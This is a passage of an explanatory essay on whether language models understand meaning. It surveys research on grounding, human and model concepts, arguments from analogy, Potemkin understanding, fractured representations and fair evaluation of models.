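The gap was much wider when the models had to say what came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into sensations and movements, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and associations with other words. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models offered more word associations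 than people did and fewer inner states. The original participants had worked with German words and the models with English translations, but a second experiment with other words and categories gave similar results. Model size made no reliable difference, and the models were much more like one another than like people.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these aspects of meaning when asked about them but, unlike people, do not use them spontaneously. This may well be because models have no experiences to draw on. But developers also train chatbots to give general, informative answers, and a chatbot that has learned not to talk about its feelings will list fewer of them. Comparing the same models before and after chatbot training would help separate these two possible causes.

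### Colour without sight, and sight without practice

People who lack a sense offer another test of what language can replace. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what sighted adults and adults blind from birth know about colour. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But they agreed with sighted people that two bananas, or two stop signs, will probably be the same colour, while two cars may well differ. The two groups also made similar predictions about invented objects and gave similar explanations. The blind participants had evidently learned what colour depends on in natural and manufactured things, and could apply this to things they had never heard of.

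This counts against the view that a concept of colour has to come from seeing colours. But it also supports the claim that language models understand colour only partly, because blind people have four other senses and a body. They know directly what a surface is, how bananas soften as they ripen and why a sign has to attract attention, and they can use this knowledge to understand talk about colour. In Harnad's terms, their indirect grounding of colour words rests on this direct experience. Language models also seem to have the opposite strengths. A model trained on text will readily say that a banana is yellow, the kind of fact that blind participants were less likely to give.

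The reverse case is someone who has a sense but has not yet learned to connect it with the others. In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would know which was which by sight if they gained it. Richard Held and colleagues tested this in 2011 with five children and teenagers in India, shortly after treatment had given them useful sight. The participants felt or saw a shape like a toy building block, then tried to pick it out from two. They were right 98 per cent of the time when they felt both the shape and the choices, and 92 per cent when they saw both. When they felt the shape but had to pick it out by sight, they were right only 58 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Some were tested again later and had improved greatly, one within about a week, without special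 training.

So the two senses did not share a code for shape that the children could use as soon as they could see. They could tell the shapes apart by sight, but needed some experience of seeing and touching the same things to connect the two senses. Their rapid improvement suggests that the brain was well prepared to make the connection. The experiment provides little evidence about language, since the shapes had no names and nobody tried describing them. But it does suggest that giving a system a second kind of input is not enough to join the two in one concept.

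### Does a camera ground a model's words?

Harnad holds that a language model without sensorimotor grounding doesn't know what its words mean, however well it uses them. Pavlick (2023) asks instead whether such a model can help explain how adults understand language, and argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that its lack of grounding does not rule this out. The answer depends on the model's competence, meaning its internal representations and processes, and mistakes alone reveal little about these. A text-only model might have learned much the same structure of meanings as a person, but in a different way. Pavlick does not claim that this has happened, and says she is deliberately defending what seems to be the minority view. She limits her argument to adults' finished understanding, because children clearly don't learn language by reading the internet.

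Both can be right. A map drawn entirely from travellers' reports may show the correct distances between towns, and so help explain how the inhabitants find their way, even though the mapmaker has never been there. The colour wheel that Marjieh and colleagues recovered from text is much like such a map. The poor motor ratings suggest that parts of the map are still missing, which is a problem for Pavlick's position only if those parts are essential to how people understand language.

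A camera or microphone would give a model information about the world that does not come from someone else's words. If the model calls something a dog because of what the camera shows, the word is causally connected to actual dogs. By the usual definition, this connection gives the model some grounding, and more than a text-only model has.

How much images add depends on training. In models such as LLaVA, which began as text models, pictures may serve mainly to retrieve concepts that the text has already shaped. Such a model could learn to recognise a rose without learning anything else about roses. Captions also direct the model's attention to what people chose to mention, so it may learn little about the rest of the picture. But images can do more for some words. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sandro Pezzelle and colleagues in which training on images as well as text made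 models' representations more like people's for pairs of concrete words, though it hardly helped with abstract ones.

Cameras and microphones are least able to fill the largest gaps in the ratings, because they don't register hunger, the weight of a watering can or the effort of pulling up a root. They also record only what is in front of them, while a gardener can turn a flower over or squeeze the stem to find out whether it breaks. Harnad's robot test requires this kind of control. Xu and colleagues hope that models with sensors and robot bodies will come closer to human concepts, and mention RT-2, a model that connects vision and language to a robot's actions.

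Robots would also allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same text and the same videos of someone handling unfamiliar objects, but let only one copy handle the objects itself. Both would then answer written questions about the objects, including some that the text and videos didn't answer. If the copy that had handled the objects did better, and could use what it had learned to predict how new objects would behave, its concepts would have gained something from action that reading and watching had not provided.

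## What can likeness to the brain tell us about whether a model understands?

Someone who hears that a language model handles information as the brain does may well conclude that it understands what it writes. Written out, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. People understand things by means of representations that hold across the senses.
2. This model has representations that hold across data types.
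3. So this model understands.

The claim about people has good support, mainly from semantic dementia, but the disease shows only that understanding needs such representations. They may not be enough, since the hub-and-spoke theory holds that people also rely on the spokes and on semantic control.

The claim about models is well supported for languages and less so for pictures and sounds. A model made to forget something by name only partly forgets it in pictures, and the reverse is also true. Models also use largely different circuits for the same task in pictures and in text.

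Even if both claims were entirely true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Birds use wings to fly, and penguins have wings, but penguins can't fly because their wings are too small for their weight. The argument can still make its conclusion more likely, as arguments from analogy sometimes do. How much more likely depends on how the shared feature, such as wings, is connected to the ability, such as flight.

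### Life on Mars and a new painkiller

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives examples of analogical arguments that differ greatly in strength. In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing a compound with a structure like morphine's. It made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests on animals and people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

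In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed analysing such arguments by listing the features of the two things in two columns, with matching features side by side. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns. Vertical relations connect the features within one column, and in a good scientific analogy they are typically causal. For example, a drug's structure causes its effects, so we have reason to expect similar effects from a drug with a similar structure. Reid had no comparable reason to think that moons or rotation produce life.

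Three further terms, from John Maynard Keynes, are useful for sorting the features themselves. Known likenesses are the positive analogy, known differences are the negative analogy, and features not yet settled either way are the neutral analogy. Here is how some of the evidence about people and models fits these three groups.

| Feature | People | Language models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar internal states for the same meaning in different forms | yes | yes, most clearly across languages | known likeness |
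| Disturbing those states changes performance | yes, with magnetic stimulation | yes, in interventions | known likeness |
| Concepts formed through the senses and action | yes | mostly formed from text | known difference |
| Largely separate systems for concepts and control | yes | not by design | known difference |
| Losing a concept by every route at once | yes, in semantic dementia | not tested with picture, sound and word together | undecided |
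| Understanding | yes | ? | inferred |

John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance adds a little probability to a conclusion unless we know it to be irrelevant. On Hesse's account, a single feature that produces understanding outweighs any number that merely accompany it, so counting similarities between a model and the brain won't settle whether the model understands. In people, damage to the front of the temporal lobes usually comes with a loss of concepts, which is evidence of a causal link between that region and understanding. The argument from likeness needs a similar link in the model, between its shared space and whatever abilities count as understanding.

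The evidence for that link is mixed. The intervention on animal sounds suggests that SALMONN can use its shared space to retrieve facts. But Opiełka and colleagues found that the attention heads that represented a relation most generally were mostly not the ones that most affected the answer.

Testing the link inside the model also means that the argument hardly depends on the comparison with the brain. If altering a model's internal state for dogs changed what it inferred about dogs from pictures, barks and words alike, that would be evidence about its grasp of dogs even if brains worked quite differently. The brain's hub is a good reason to look for something similar in a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes many arguments from analogy as aiming only to show, in this way, that an idea deserves investigation.

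An analogy can also mislead the researchers it inspires. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the lines in atomic spectra for the patterns of a vibrating object. Quantum mechanics later explained the lines in a different way. Researchers who call a model's middle layers a semantic hub may likewise look for what they expect a hub to do and miss what the layers actually do.

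Hesse's account doesn't specify which features are relevant. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* argues that Paul Bartha's later, more detailed theory has the same problem, because it still relies on unclear terms such as "causal" and "relevant". The problem is especially serious for language models, since nobody can say whether a shared space is relevant to understanding without defining understanding first.

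### One sum at three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and what counts as a solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to solve it. The implementation level describes the physical machinery.

A pupil and a language model adding 36 and 59 have the same task at the computational level, since both have to produce 95. The pupil adds 6 and 9, writes 5 and carries 1. Lindsey and colleagues traced this sum in Claude and found that the model relied partly on a rough rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92. The pupil and the model get the same answer using different algorithms and different hardware.

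*Lost in Translation* (2024) uses Marr's levels of analysis to warn that human-like output doesn't show that a model processes language as the brain does. Similar representations are better evidence, because they belong to Marr's algorithmic level, which concerns how a system carries out a task. Slides from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines describe it as "deep" when brains and models have similar representations despite their different hardware.

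But an algorithm also has steps, and similar representations don't show whether two systems follow the same ones. For this reason, Murphy objected to treating brain alignment as evidence of a mechanism, and Nastase and colleagues limited their claim to a shared format.

The levels are harder to separate in a language model than in this example. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls them a "leaky abstraction" because researchers have to argue for where the boundaries lie. For instance, an attention head could count as a step in the algorithm or as part of the machinery that carries it out. If it is machinery, the difference between attention heads and neurons matters no more than the difference between a pencil and a pen.

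### What would count as understanding?

People who disagree about whether models understand often mean different things by "understand". The table sets out four accounts of understanding, and its last column gives a rough judgement of how much a match with the brain should count under each.

| Understanding is | Most relevant evidence | Weight of a match with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable ability | Performance in unfamiliar situations | Slight |
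| Having the right internal model | Features, circuits and interventions | Some, as a guide to what to look for |
| Reference to the world | How the words connect to things | Almost none |
| Conscious grasp | Theories of consciousness | Depends on the theory |

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell defends a version of the ability account. In Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, she describes the core of understanding as being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation. A match with the brain matters here only because a model that organises knowledge as people do might also extend it as people do, and direct tests of that ability are better evidence. Mitchell based her doubts partly on the failures of now-old GPT models at puzzles with an unfamiliar alphabet. On this account, the much higher scores of 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set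 of games that players must work out as they play, count in the models' favour regardless of how the models work internally.

On another view, what matters is the structure behind the answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own internal structure:

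- Conceptual understanding connects the many forms in which one thing appears, by means of a single feature.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding replaces a store of memorised facts with a compact circuit that captures the rule behind them.

Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. Its strongest activity came only with this bridge, which suggests that it was not a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum activity and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the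 Golden Gate Bridge.

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that the feature is about the bridge, since any system that compresses text well will have states that correlate with the things people write about. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the feature also affects what the model does, and that the model can misapply it. On some philosophical theories, a state has the function of representing a bridge if a selection process preserved it because it represented a bridge. Training is such a process, so it counts as an error when the feature is active in the wrong place, as when Claude described itself as a bridge.

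Research on shared spaces matters more to this account than to the other three, because conceptual understanding is very nearly the ability to treat "dog", 狗 and a photograph as the same thing. The account doesn't require the feature to resemble anything in a brain, though. Beckmann and Queloz also expect sophisticated circuits to work alongside crude rules of thumb, so one model could understand some things and only match patterns for others.

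Emily Bender and Alexander Koller took a much stricter position in 2020. They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate, and argue that a system trained only on the form of text can't learn it. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. It does well at small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. On their view, even a perfect match between the octopus's internal states and a human brain would not connect its words to anything outside language. The argument applies less clearly to models that also take in pictures and sound, where the question is how far those inputs provide that connection.

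Some people use "understanding" to mean consciously grasping what something means, and researchers have drawn on brain theories to assess whether AI systems could be conscious. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories, including global workspace theory, and checked AI systems against them. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. Their method assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this and argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If he is right, a computational likeness to the brain would show very little about whether a model is conscious. The workspace comparison by Gurnee and colleagues bears on this debate more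 than the semantic hub does, because the hub theory is about knowledge rather than consciousness. Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that a realistic possibility of conscious AI in the near future is reason enough to start preparing for AI systems that may have moral status, though they did not claim that existing models were conscious.

### Defining a haiku and writing one

Both the ability account and the internal-model account treat a good answer as a sign of something more general. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask when a good answer is such a sign. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one, so a few questions are enough to reveal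 it.

They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not, with f* as the correct interpretation. A keystone, S, is a smallest set of questions that no person with a wrong interpretation would answer entirely correctly. A model has Potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

A model with "Potemkin understanding" passes a test that would prove understanding in a person, but still has the concept wrong. The name comes from the legend of Potemkin's fake villages, which were only façades.

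The team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models still misjudged whether an example fitted it about 28 per cent of the time, and they failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to write or edit an example. (The published figure for judging examples is 0.55, because the team doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.) GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

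The researchers also had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge which it was. GPT-4o's judgement conflicted with its first answer about 32 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, a reasoning model. But o3-mini did slightly worse than average in another test, in which models graded their own answers to questions they had written.

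Nobody gave the tasks to people, which is the study's obvious weakness. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly, and its guess is that people would fail less often. However, it halves all three failure rates to undo a doubling that Mancoridis and colleagues had applied to only one, which makes the models look better than they were.

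Mancoridis and colleagues reply to the worry about difficulty with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. The examples are convincing, but they don't show how common such mistakes are. The whole comparison also depends on the empirical claim that people who define a concept correctly will always use it correctly.

The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra followed an unusual definition given in the prompt on 99.8 per cent of 1,244 items, compared with 63 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This task is easier in one respect, because the model is given the definition. When GPT-5.4 had to work out the rule of a grid puzzle, it often solved the puzzle but then failed to use the rule in other ways, so the gap has not disappeared.

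It can also be hard to tell which mistakes show a lack of understanding. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice faults in altered definitions. All the models missed 69 of the faults, 62 of which were in the definition's structure, such as a missing part. One version of Claude Opus 4.6 accepted an incomplete definition while supplying the missing part in its reasoning. A human expert might easily do the same, reading what the definition ought to say, and the researchers accept that some of the omissions would be difficult for people to notice too.

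*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) groups Potemkin understanding with the reversal curse, in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. The paper concludes that models' understanding in use is real but uneven.

In people, the abilities to define, recognise and use a thing usually occur together, along with a representation of it that holds across the senses. Finding one of these in a person is therefore good evidence of the others. Models can have one without the rest, so a brain-like representation is weaker evidence of these abilities in a model than in a person.

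### Two networks that draw the same skull

If correct answers can mislead, it might help to look inside the model. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can reveal. It compares two small networks that take the position of a point and produce its colour. Each network draws a picture of the same skull when it is run on every point.

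The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which of 15 should have offspring. The copy had the same design but started from random connections, which ordinary training adjusted until the network reproduced the skull. Each unit's activity can be drawn as a picture, so the researchers could see how each network built up the skull. The original network had distinct units for features such as the eyes and mouth. Its left-right symmetry appeared early and lasted through the layers, while the copy showed no symmetry until its final layer.

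Changing one connection at a time in the bred network sometimes widened the skull's mouth or made it wink, whereas doing so in the copy produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because one regularity is split among several unconnected parts, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent things separate.

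Since the networks give almost identical outputs for every possible input, no test of their outputs would reveal the difference. On the internal-model account, only the bred network understands that the skull is symmetrical. On the ability account, both understand equally well until they have to learn something new, such as a skull with a different expression, which should be easier for the bred network.

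It is much less certain that language models are like the copy. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They are right that this doesn't show the procedures have merged, but then such mistakes can support the hypothesis while their disappearance hardly counts against it. Evidence from inside models is more useful. Nikankin and colleagues found separate but interchangeable circuits for pictures and text, which look fractured, while the features for smallness that Claude uses in three languages look unified.

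The copy may also exaggerate the problem because it was trained to reproduce a single picture, and nothing rewarded it for finding a structure that would suit other skulls. The bred network's ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, because people had liked them that way. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many examples might produce unified representations, though they doubt that it would help where data are scarce. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies the question using artificial data made from independent parts, and reports that transformers learn to represent the parts separately. In one case, representing the parts separately takes 10 dimensions, while representing every combination takes 242.

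Better training might also help. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that learns to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first for activity that compresses easily. This made a network that drew a butterfly much more orderly inside. They also tried the method on a small transformer learning division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The transformer learned to solve new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. Both systems are tiny, and the method has not yet been shown to work on a language model.

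A semantic hub is close to the unified ideal, since it uses the same pattern for a dog in every kind of data. But people's knowledge is probably fractured in places too, so if fractures rule out understanding, they also rule out some human understanding. For example, how well people test a rule in the Wason card task depends on what the rule is about, much as GPT-3's success at adding depended on what it was counting.

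### When a difference is not a failure

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways of judging models unfairly. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to treat every wrong answer as proof that a model lacks an ability, when something else about the test may have caused the error. Psychologists routinely allow for such factors in people, such as nerves that make a student fail an exam on a subject she knows.

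In one of their examples, an earlier study had found that people matched distant subjects and verbs in sentences with nested clauses better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, which the models had not. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people.

The dispute over the letter puzzles behind Mitchell's doubts is harder to settle. In one, if abcd becomes abce, then ijkl should become ijkm. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat people at such puzzles. When Martha Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, the models did much worse, while people still did well. Webb's team replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did poorly without a tool such as Python, so the failure was weak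 evidence about their ability to reason by analogy.

Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. They call something an auxiliary demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Counting seems to meet both conditions. Without such a standard, a defender of the model could excuse any failure by pointing to another skill the task required. The better defence is to remove the demand, for example by letting the model use a tool to count, and see whether it then succeeds. On Mitchell's account, the original failure would still matter somewhat, because a system that needs help with counting is less reliable in new situations.

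It is also unfair to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. Competence depends on how general the method is. A model with a general method for addition would be competent even if no person adds that way, whereas a model that had only memorised a huge table of sums would fail on any sum outside the table. Claude's rough rule for 36 + 59 therefore isn't a defect merely because schools don't teach it, but it would be one if it worked only for some numbers.

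Human cognition is still the natural place to start, since it is the only clear case of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a guide to what to look for, but not as a list of conditions a model must meet. On this view, evidence that a model lacks a semantic hub would count against its understanding only if researchers also found that its concepts failed to carry over between data types.

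Mitchell and David Krakauer went further in 2023, suggesting that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems. They expect large statistical models to do best on problems that call for enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where there is little data but strong causes to work out. Science News also reports Mitchell's view that machine understanding may be unlike ours. If so, a model's differences from the brain could help predict where it will succeed and fail. For example, a model with rich knowledge of text but separate routes for pictures should be dependable in a written discussion of plant diseases, but much less so when shown a diseased leaf on camera.
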